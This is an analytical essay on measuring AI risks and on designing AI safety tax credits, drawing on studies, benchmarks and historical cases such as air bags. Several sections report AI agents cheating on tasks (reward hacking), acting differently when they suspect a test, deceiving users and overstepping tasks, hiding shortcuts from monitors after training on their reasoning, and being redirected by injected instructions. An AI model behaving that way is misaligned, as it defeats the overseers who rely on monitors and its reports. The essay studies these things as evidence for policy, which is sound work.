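Another common safeguard is a monitor, usually a second AI model that reviews what an agent does. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning. If a flagged violation counts as a stopped one, adding the reasoning lowered *s* from 81 to 49 per cent. OpenAI's documentation does not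 give the number of records or explain the drop, and in other researchers' tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems. A single figure for how well monitoring works would not show how much the result varies between tests and with what the monitor reads.

There is less evidence about *d*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests how often hidden or hostile instructions in a prompt can change a model's behaviour. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists success rates for such attacks of 2.3 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent against an Nvidia model. If protection against misuse varies roughly as much, someone refused by one model can try another. The attacker loses little by switching if the less protected model is just as capable, but a lot if only the best-protected models can do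 what the attacker wants. A filter on the most capable model may therefore prevent much harm at first, but far less once a poorly protected rival becomes as capable.

### What AI adds to an attacker's chances

To estimate *n* and *h*, researchers need to know what attackers could do without the AI system. The most direct method is a controlled trial in which untrained people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as growing an ordinary microbe. A randomly chosen half can use an AI model and the internet, while the rest can use only the internet. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

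Small trials give imprecise estimates. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 10 of 100 succeed with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 2 to plus 12 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference or might have more than tripled the success rate. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling from 5 to 10 per cent, and weeks of laboratory work for 860 novices is expensive. Several developers reported in 2025 that they could not rule out that a model helps novices build biological weapons. When developers report this, the model may be dangerous or the test may be too weak to tell.

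The British government's summary of AISI's work is more definite. It reports that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. But succeeding at one procedure is far from having a weapon, and a trial can't measure how many people want one. Adding a third group that uses the same model with its safeguards on would show how much of the help the safeguards remove. This would give a better estimate of the safety benefit than a jailbreak test does, but it would need even more volunteers.

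Evaluators can also test a model without a human partner. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated company network hardened against intrusion. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems, and has to take administrative control of the research division's computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

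Most attackers could afford that price. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. On the other hand, better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The test is strong evidence that the capability exists, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about *n*.

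### Misbehaviour in tests and in use

Researchers can at least count how often AI agents misbehave on their own. In December 2026 Gray Swan published a benchmark of how often agents cheat. Cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*, usually means passing an automatic check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1 per cent. The highest rates Fakti.bg lists are 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

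These are rates per opportunity. An agent that meets 100 chances to cheat in a day would cheat about once a day at 0.8 per cent and four times a day at 4.1 per cent, and a company might run thousands of agents. For this reason, Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. To estimate *n* from its rates, someone would have to find out how often agents get such chances in ordinary work. To estimate *h*, they would also need to know how much harm a typical cheat does, which in many cases is probably a few wasted hours.

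The test rates may also be too low, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. According to Exame, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. These figures could miss some cases, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

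*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with plausible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification or tampering with the code that checks the answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, quotes Thaman's finding that the models gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the episodes in which they cheated. A monitor looking for a stated rationale would have missed the other 28 per cent.

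More encouragingly, CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers instead attributed cheating to developers' training techniques. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train models, and the very wide spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that some already have. But even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the total will rise as people give agents more work.

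Incident reports cover what happens outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. It finds both in 25 cases. A list like this shows that the danger is real and gives some idea of *h*, but it can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident or how many incidents went unreported.

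The companies' disclosures have the same problem. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, while Anthropic has disclosed two events, and Google and Meta one each. These figures do not show that OpenAI's agents are the most dangerous, because OpenAI's figure counts affected organizations while the others count events, and companies that look harder find more incidents. In several of the cases, Irregular, an Israeli testing firm, was evaluating the agents, so some attempts to measure the danger also caused harm.

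### Better scores without better safety

A score can improve while the harm it is meant to track stays the same. In a 2024 study that popularized the term *safetywashing* (presenting ordinary progress as safety progress), Ren and colleagues examined benchmarks meant to measure how harmless AI models are. According to Casper and colleagues' summary, many of these benchmarks mostly reflected the models' general capabilities. A more capable model understands the questions better and so scores higher, even if nobody has worked on its safety. Its developer can then present the higher score as safety progress. Some of the underlying progress may make the model safer, but it would have happened anyway, so it shouldn't be counted as the effect of a safety measure.

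Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, propose five checks on whether a benchmark supports the conclusions people draw from it: whether the test covers the relevant cases, whether it agrees with an established standard, whether it measures the intended quality, whether its results hold in other settings, and whether it takes account of how people will use them. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and gives little support to the claim that it can reason like a graduate student.

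By the same standard, Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats in those 25 scenarios, but it would take much more evidence to show that the model is honest. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify risk, so a wrong inference from a benchmark could lead regulators to restrict a safe system or trust an unsafe one.

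Cheating makes the problem worse, since an agent can cheat on a safety test as it can on any other. NIST, the American standards agency, warns evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws that let agents score without doing the work, and presents a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them. This is progress in measurement, although it mainly shows that some earlier scores deserved less trust than people gave them.

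Training against a measure can also make the measure less accurate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but undisclosed ones rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it a large success. In the chain, *s* looked high because the misbehaviour had moved to where the monitor could not see it, which raises *d*.

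A regulator could easily make the same mistake by passing a law that rewards developers for low rates of misbehaviour in monitored reasoning. The simplest way to comply might be to train models to write less about what they are doing.

### What more time would reveal

Whether waiting improves the estimate depends on which link is uncertain. Research can reduce the uncertainty in *s*. AISI or OpenAI could repeat the monitoring exercise with more records and find out why the extra reasoning made the monitor worse. Larger trials could settle how much current models help novices. Much of this work would take months, and some of it is already under way.

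But the systems change in the meantime. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Those models succeeded on nearly 100 per cent of the longest tasks in the set, and AISI could not have calculated that length reliably without capping how much text they could process. Zero Energy is much harder, and the new models did better on it than an older one. But both solved it in every completed run, so it can already distinguish between them only by time and cost. METR, which also had to find harder tasks in 2026, says that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

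Oversight has a similar problem. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents might become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had compared that forecast with tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes oversight more important even as it gets harder.

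These trends cover only a few months, and a new technique could reverse them. Still, anyone who proposes waiting for better measurement of *s* should explain why the next year will differ from the last.

Other uncertainties can be reduced only by observing how people use the systems. Laboratory tests cannot show how many criminals will try a new model, how often an agent in an accounting department will have a chance to cheat, or where attackers will go when a filter stops them. For common harms such as fraud, a year of good records could narrow the estimates a great deal, which is a sound reason to wait before deciding how strict a rule against them should be.

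The risk of a rare disaster is hard to estimate from a short record without one. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per flight. By the same standard, three years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only a monthly chance of catastrophe above about 8 per cent. Even that assumes the systems stay the same throughout, which they won't.

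Some evidence already exists but stays inside companies. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. As a result, they wrote, governments and independent researchers may learn late what AI can do. AISI's leaders also had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems. They acknowledged that they did not know when or how much AI development would speed up, and many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates.

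The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and that the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister later said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, and was confident that this would continue. Because this testing depends on goodwill, it can stop producing evidence at any time. The British government also plans rules on reporting AI incidents, which could provide a denominator for some of the counts above if they also made companies record how much work their agents do. If policy were delayed without such rules, most of this evidence would not improve.

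### Who supplies the evidence

Developers run most of the tests, own the usage records and decide what to publish. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it gives scores without explaining what they mean and switches between two older models in its comparisons so that the new one always wins. Even when a government does the testing, the developer can set conditions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's systems, and that AISI thought this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

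Academic research also has ties to industry. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also cite an earlier study in which most of the computer science academics examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Another study they cite examined 100 influential machine learning papers and found that the values expressed in them overwhelmingly concerned system performance, and far less often user rights or ethical principles. These influences affect which links in the chain researchers study, though they don't make any particular result wrong.

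A developer has reason to overstate how well its own safeguards work, and if regulators believe it, they will underestimate what a mandatory safeguard would add. There are also incentives to exaggerate the danger. Companies that sell security testing gain when customers worry, and a developer may like the publicity of having a model that people consider powerful enough to be dangerous. The results from Gray Swan's tracker don't make everyone who worked on it look good. Nvidia helped introduce 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, and an Nvidia model has the worst rate of resistance to attack that Fakti.bg lists.

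The best data on what companies cite to regulators comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

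Commenters of all kinds commonly cited their own research, and businesses did not do so unusually often. Just 38 commenters, including civil society groups, produced 55 per cent of the self-citations. About 42 per cent of all research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, against 38.5 per cent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

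Tran and colleagues argue that the low number of business citations conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The complaint is reasonable, but citations don't measure the quality of evidence or its influence. Companies can also reach policymakers through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, which the study does not cover. Much of the information regulators need to estimate *n* and *h* is not in any paper. University researchers can publish a careful test of a monitor, but only the developer has the logs that would show how often its agents misbehave in ordinary use.

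## Estimating the cost of a badly calibrated policy

The best argument for waiting is that, without the developers' logs, a government has to base any safety incentive on a rough guess at the benefit. A government that doesn't know what a safety measure prevents can pay too little to change anything, pay so much that it funds waste, or pay for the wrong work. It may never notice the mistake, because noticing would take the same evidence it lacked at the start. Meanwhile the policy gains defenders, and legislators who have passed one AI safety law may feel they have dealt with the subject.

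A subsidy rate that is only somewhat wrong does less damage than this suggests. In the simplest textbook model, where safety work rises in step with the subsidy, the loss from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. If the right subsidy were 50 per cent, the loss with a 25 per cent credit would be a quarter of the loss with no credit. If the right subsidy were 10 per cent, the loss with the same credit would be 2.25 times the loss with none. The 25 per cent credit is better than nothing whenever the right rate is above 12.5 per cent.

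But this arithmetic assumes that the credit buys safety research, and most of the trouble with tax credits comes from their buying something else.

### Two designs for a safety tax credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the 25 per cent credit. Its main example of the problem is OpenAI, which promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult NIST and other agencies on what qualifies. Developers could redact sensitive findings before publishing them. Their public safety plans would have to cover risk assessment, security, human oversight and incident response, and Haykel adds a statement of what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The credit would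 lapse after ten years, giving companies time to plan and Congress an occasion to review the results.

The rule that a developer must spend more than it did the year before is meant to stop it from claiming the credit for work it would have done anyway. But Haykel's worked example applies the 25 per cent rate to all qualifying spending, so the previous year's figure only determines whether a developer qualifies. On that reading, a developer that raised its safety budget from $39.9 million to $40 million could earn a credit of $10 million, or $100 for each new dollar. A developer that spent a steady $50 million a year would get nothing, while one that alternated between $40 million and $60 million would collect $15 million every second year, though both would spend the same total over each two years.

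Congress could instead pay only for the increase. Such credits buy more new research per unit of support but may distort its timing, according to fteval's *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives*. The distortion is severe when the baseline is the previous year's spending. An extra dollar of research earns 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents then. At 5 per cent interest, the developer's net gain is about 1.2 cents. A baseline fixed in advance, such as average spending in the three years before the law passed, would avoid this but slowly go out of date.

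Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combine a credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They add a recapture rule that takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. In the earlier draft that Narotzki reviewed, qualifying costs include alignment research, testing against attacks and training staff in secure design. A developer whose system caused foreseeable harm to infrastructure or the public would also pay a tax surcharge.

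Recapture can correct the calibration afterwards, since the public gets its money back if the developer turns out to be unsafe. But a developer then loses money by admitting a failure, and much of the evidence on failures comes from developers' own disclosures. Waiving part of the recapture for prompt reporting would reduce that problem. Recapture also can't take back more than the government gave, so a developer that received $10 million can lose only $10 million this way, however large the disaster. Any penalty beyond that has to come from the surcharge.

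### Paying for work already planned

*Additionality* is the share of subsidized safety work that would not have happened without the subsidy. The public cost of each new dollar of research is the credit rate divided by the additionality. Suppose developers claim a 25 per cent credit on $1 billion of safety research, which costs the public $250 million. If $300 million of the research is new, real safety work, the public pays $0.83 for each new dollar. If only $100 million is, the public pays $2.50.

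Economists have studied this for ordinary research credits, with very mixed results. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, combined company research surveys with tax records from 19 countries. They found that a dollar of tax relief brings about 60 cents of new research on average, and almost nothing from firms that are both large and research-intensive. A column on VoxEU gives figures by company size. The British tax authority is far more positive about its credit for large companies in HMRC's *Evaluation of the research and development expenditure credit*. Applied to the $250 million example, and treating pounds and euros as dollars, their estimates give these results:

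| Evidence | New research per $1 of credit | Public cost per new $1 | New research from $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, credit for large companies | $2.40 to $2.70 | $0.37 to $0.42 | $600 million to $675 million |
| VoxEU, small firms | over $1.40 | under $0.71 | over $350 million |
| Appelt and colleagues, average | $0.60 | $1.67 | $150 million |
| VoxEU, large firms | about $0.40 | $2.50 | $100 million |
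| Appelt and colleagues, large research-intensive firms | near zero | very high | almost none |

Frontier developers are mostly large and research-intensive, so the bottom rows look like the best starting point. HMRC's estimate comes from an evaluation of its own scheme and, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, applies to regular claimants. However, Appelt and colleagues measured how tax relief changes a firm's total research, while a safety credit only has to change how a developer divides its research. Arbel makes this argument in AI Frontiers and says that OpenAI's safety team ended up with 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20. A small shift towards safety would be a large proportional increase from such a low base.

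The same episode can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had the computing power and preferred to use it elsewhere. If an hour of computing costs $2 and brings in $4 when used on a product, a 50-cent credit for using it on safety won't change the company's decision.

A credit for frontier developers might also displace safety work by their customers. In Tsoy's model, the firms that use a language model add safety training until it reaches the level they want. If they want 100 units and the provider supplies 40, they add 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's share to 60, they add only 40, and the total is still 100. The subsidy raises the total only if it is large enough that the firms stop adding any, or if they were adding none to begin with. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which customers probably do little safety work that a subsidy could displace.

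If additionality is low, the credit wastes public money, but most of the $250 million would go to developers' shareholders, so society would lose less than the Treasury. Paying $2.50 for a dollar of research is also worthwhile if the research prevents enough harm. If the credit fails, safety spending will follow the same path as before. This will be hard to detect with only a handful of frontier developers, because economists usually estimate additionality by comparing many firms. Congress could require developers to file their planned safety budgets before it sets the rate, but developers would have a reason to understate those budgets.

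### Giving ordinary work a new name

A developer can raise its reported safety spending without doing anything new, because training that makes a model both safer and more useful could be counted as spending on either.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 24.2 per cent of the research companies reported under a Chinese tax programme was relabelled expenses. If AI developers relabelled the same share of their $1 billion in claims, and all of it appeared as new work, a reported increase of $300 million would contain only $58 million of real research. The public would then pay $4.31 for each new dollar of research. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that where relabelling is common, tax cuts for firms that pass a spending threshold work better than ordinary credits. This supports having some kind of baseline,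 though not necessarily one that moves every year.

Britain found the scale of the problem hard to estimate. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the government put error and fraud in its research tax relief for small and medium-sized companies at £430 million for 2021-22. *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that HMRC later put the figure for research reliefs that year at £1.34 billion, or 17.6 per cent of their cost. The later figure may cover more schemes, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, because small and medium-sized companies accounted for most of the fraud. The total loss on the relief for these companies has probably reached several billion pounds, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax measures to encourage economic growth* (2024).

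Stricter administration helped. HMRC made a detailed claim form compulsory in August 2023 and increased its compliance staff for research reliefs from 100 to more than 500, according to Cooper Parry's *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*. Error and fraud fell to 9.9 per cent in 2022-23 and to an official estimate of 5.9 per cent in 2024-25, according to Ross Martin's *NAO flags fraud and error at HMRC*. The improvement took several years, and error and fraud still cost £481 million a year after it.

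Arbel says the most serious objection to these subsidies is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. He and Eyal-Cohen propose that developers formally attest to their claims and that auditors check them. He also argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputations. But a developer can profit without diverting any of the subsidy, since relabelling $10 million of existing work as safety research earns it $2.5 million.

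Auditing a few large developers should at least be easier than auditing thousands of small claimants. But the IRS would have to decide whether research was for safety, which is harder than deciding only whether it was research, as HMRC does. Auditors could look for safety spending that jumps while safety researchers' hours and computing stay flat. OpenAI already records its researchers' workweeks by area, so developers can collect data for this check.

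### Pulling research towards what is easy to count

A tax credit for safety research can favour the wrong projects even when developers claim it honestly. A developer normally funds a project if it is worth more to the company than it costs. A 25 per cent credit cuts the cost of a one-dollar project to 75 cents, so it changes the decision only for projects worth between 75 cents and a dollar to the company. Most of these will be close to ordinary product work, such as a privacy feature that customers nearly want enough to pay for. The case for government action is strongest for research on dangers that the whole world shares, but that research might be worth only 10 cents on the dollar to the developer, so a 25 per cent credit would leave it unfunded.

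The eight qualifying areas make this more likely. Data privacy and human-AI collaboration qualify for the same rate as alignment, so a developer can choose the area that brings it the most profit. The duty to publish also favours work that can be published quickly, and developers can still use benchmark scores for safetywashing. The warning sign would be a growing number of papers and scores with no fall in the number of failures that outside testers find.

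Arbel cites as a precedent the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so they could make money from a drug that succeeded. The drug regulator judged whether each drug worked, but no agency yet certifies that an alignment method works. To deal with this, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose starting with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refining them as the field matures. That makes the first version easier to administer, but it subsidizes spending whether or not the research succeeds.

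Paying a higher rate for research that no customer would buy should work better, if an expert panel can identify such research. Arbel also suggests letting developers license safety techniques to competitors at modest royalties, which would give them a return on methods that rivals now copy for free. He proposes a public leaderboard and a presidential medal as well, arguing that nobody can reliably fake prestige. But developers can train their models to score well on a leaderboard.

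### Burdening small firms

Claiming a credit has fixed costs. If the paperwork costs $200,000, a developer with $40 million of qualifying research hardly notices, but a start-up with $800,000 would spend its entire credit on the claim. Appelt and colleagues find that in an average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms that do research receive tax relief for it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposed credit is aimed at frontier developers, so a small company that specializes in finding flaws in other companies' models would probably get nothing. This is a serious omission if small firms respond to credits as strongly as most of the evidence in the table suggests. A credit is also worthless, at least at first, to a company that owes no tax. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that run at a loss, and Appelt and colleagues recommend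 refunds, preferential rates for smaller firms and credits against payroll taxes.

These remedies conflict with the remedy for relabelling. Detailed forms and audits deter false claims, but they also raise the fixed cost for honest small claimants. A government could accept simple claims below a low ceiling and audit a random sample of them, which limits what any one false claim can cost. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that small firms can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team, whereas AI-specific rules may require one. A tax credit therefore probably burdens small firms less than a duty to test. The sign that either policy has gone wrong is that small companies stop claiming or leave the market while the largest developers carry on.

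### Helping the wrong developer

A subsidy changes the behaviour of the recipient's rivals as well. Jensen, with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, studied this in 2023 with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's performance is

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*,

where *X*ₚ is the computing it spends on performance. Its safety is

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*),

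where *X*ₛ is the computing it spends on safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and *α* and *β* how well they scale. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The number *s* is the odds of avoiding disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs everyone.

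If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by *c*, its safety odds change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 2, quadrupling both kinds of computing halves the safety odds, which raises a 10 per cent chance of disaster to 18 per cent. If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the same increase cuts the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. So whether cheaper computing for everyone makes the race safer depends on *θ*, which nobody has measured.

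Subsidizing one developer lets it afford more safety, but its rival may cut safety to keep up. A small subsidy may not solve this problem, but a large enough one does, because the rival can no longer compete and the recipient has little reason to hurry. In the model, the more safety-conscious developer is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. Subsidizing that developer usually improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rival, but often reduces safety if the gap is small.

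The results also depend on how the model defines caution. If the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more in a disaster, it can be safer to subsidize the careless one. The careless developer is then under less pressure to cut corners, and the careful one cuts only a few in response. Jensen and his co-authors found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they have not proven that the patterns always hold. The patterns are still a good reason to doubt that a government can tell which developer is safest to subsidize.

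They are a weaker objection to a tax credit. The subsidy in the model makes all computing cheaper, while the credit pays only for safety work and is open to every frontier developer on the same terms. The objection regains its force if developers relabel capability work as safety work, or if only profitable developers can use the credit. The economist Dziuda also told UChicago Harris that governments could change the race itself by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would mean accepting a more concentrated industry.

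Badly calibrated rules can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the developer of a general-purpose system and the specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer can invest less in safety and rely on the specialists to meet the legal minimum. In one example with three specialists, such a standard lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a standard for the developer prevented this. The result challenges the position of Casado's firm, which wants the law to focus on how people use AI.

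But the effect may come from how they set up the model. When Tsoy included competition among the specialists and more detailed bargaining, minimum standards never reduced total safety investment. Very strict standards could still slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A government that fears either mistake can set moderate standards at both levels, as Laufer and colleagues also recommend.

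### Creating beneficiaries who resist change

A tax credit can fail and still be popular with the companies that receive it. Even ITIF (2013), an American think tank defending research credits, conceded that some tax incentives, such as those for the fossil fuel industry, outlive their usefulness, and that others exist only to serve special interests.

AI developers already lobby over tax definitions. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports a change that would let companies claim the ordinary research credit for computing capacity they reserve in another company's data centre. The existing rule is meant to stop a company from renting its own computer back to itself. OpenAI may well be right that the rule is out of date, but the companies that gain most from a broad definition are also the best placed to argue for one. If a safety credit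 had eight qualifying areas, they could lobby to broaden the definition of each. A wider definition or an early renewal without new evidence that the credit works would be a warning sign.

The ten-year limit is meant to address this, but the ordinary research credit was officially temporary for 34 years before Congress made it permanent. Ten years is also a long time in AI. Arbel notes that Congress could raise or lower the subsidy as capabilities advance. That would allow earlier corrections if the law required an evaluation first.

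### Air bags

American air bag rules show the losses a miscalibrated safety policy can cause, because the authorities counted the results. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that automatic restraints (air bags or seat belts that fasten themselves) could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1991, after a long political and legal fight, Congress required front air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. NHTSA estimates that front air bags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, less than a quarter of the original figure, and 50,457 between 1987 and 2017.

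Much of the gap arose because more Americans began wearing seat belts. Few wore them in 1977, but about 90 per cent did by 2017, so belts now save many of the people whom the forecasters expected air bags to save. A forecast of what an AI safety measure will prevent could also prove too high if developers improve their safeguards for other reasons.

The early air bags also killed people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, citing NHTSA, reports more than 290 deaths, many of them of children, from front air bags inflating in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Braver and colleagues found in 1997 that passenger air bags cut deaths among front-seat passengers in frontal crashes by 18 per cent, but raised them by 34 per cent for children under ten.

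The deaths resulted partly from the design of NHTSA's test, which required the bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles an hour. To pass, manufacturers made bags that inflated with great force. Tests in the 1970s had already suggested that this could kill a child sitting close to the bag. In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers use less forceful bags, and in 2000 it ordered tests with dummies the size of small women and children. Nearly 90 per cent of the deaths occurred in vehicles made before 1998. This suggests that the changes worked, although older vehicles also had more years on the road in which deaths could occur.

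The case partly supports both sides. The forecast was too high by a factor of more than four and the first designs killed children, yet the policy saved far more people than it killed. But NHTSA could correct the rule because American authorities record every fatal crash on public roads and investigators could establish what had killed each victim. A government that regulates AI before it has comparable records of incidents may make an equally serious mistake and take much longer to find it.

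### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Industry often warns that a new rule will cost more than the government expects. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official predictions for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, with later assessments. The predictions overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

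Total costs came out lower than predicted largely because the rules had less effect than regulators had expected, sometimes because companies did not comply. In those cases the benefits were probably lower than predicted too, which makes the lower costs less comforting. The predicted cost of each unit of improvement, such as a ton of pollution removed, was often about right, and where it was wrong it was too low about as often as too high. In 2005 the White House Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 of them and underestimated it for 14.

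Rules that used economic incentives did better. Harrington and his co-authors found that regulators consistently overestimated their unit costs, apparently because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had predicted. A company that has to buy a permit for each ton of pollution saves money whenever it finds a cheaper way to cut a ton. The proposed safety credits lack this advantage because they pay a percentage of what a developer spends. A developer that did the same safety research for half the price would receive half the credit.

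## Weighing action now against waiting to learn

Governments often misjudge what a policy will cost and achieve, so they may want to study a safety measure for another year before adopting it. Economists judge such research by the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the information than without it. Research that could not change a decision therefore has no value to the person deciding. In the earlier example, a filter against cyberattacks cost $5 million and had an estimated benefit of $14 million to $1 billion a year. Even the lowest figure exceeded the cost, so a government deciding only whether to require the filter would gain almost nothing from a better estimate.

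Waiting is also worth more when acting would close off a choice. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for wilderness that people can develop but cannot restore, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

In a hypothetical case, a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. The dam would earn 10 in the first decade and 60 afterwards. The untouched valley is worth nothing in the first decade and, with equal probability, either 100 or nothing afterwards. If the government expects to learn nothing, it should build now and collect 70, because building later would earn only 60. But if it will know the valley's worth by the end of the decade, it should wait, because it can then keep a valuable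 valley (100) or dam a worthless one (60), for an average of 80. The prospect of learning makes waiting the better choice, even though the dam's earnings and the valley's average value are the same in both cases. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

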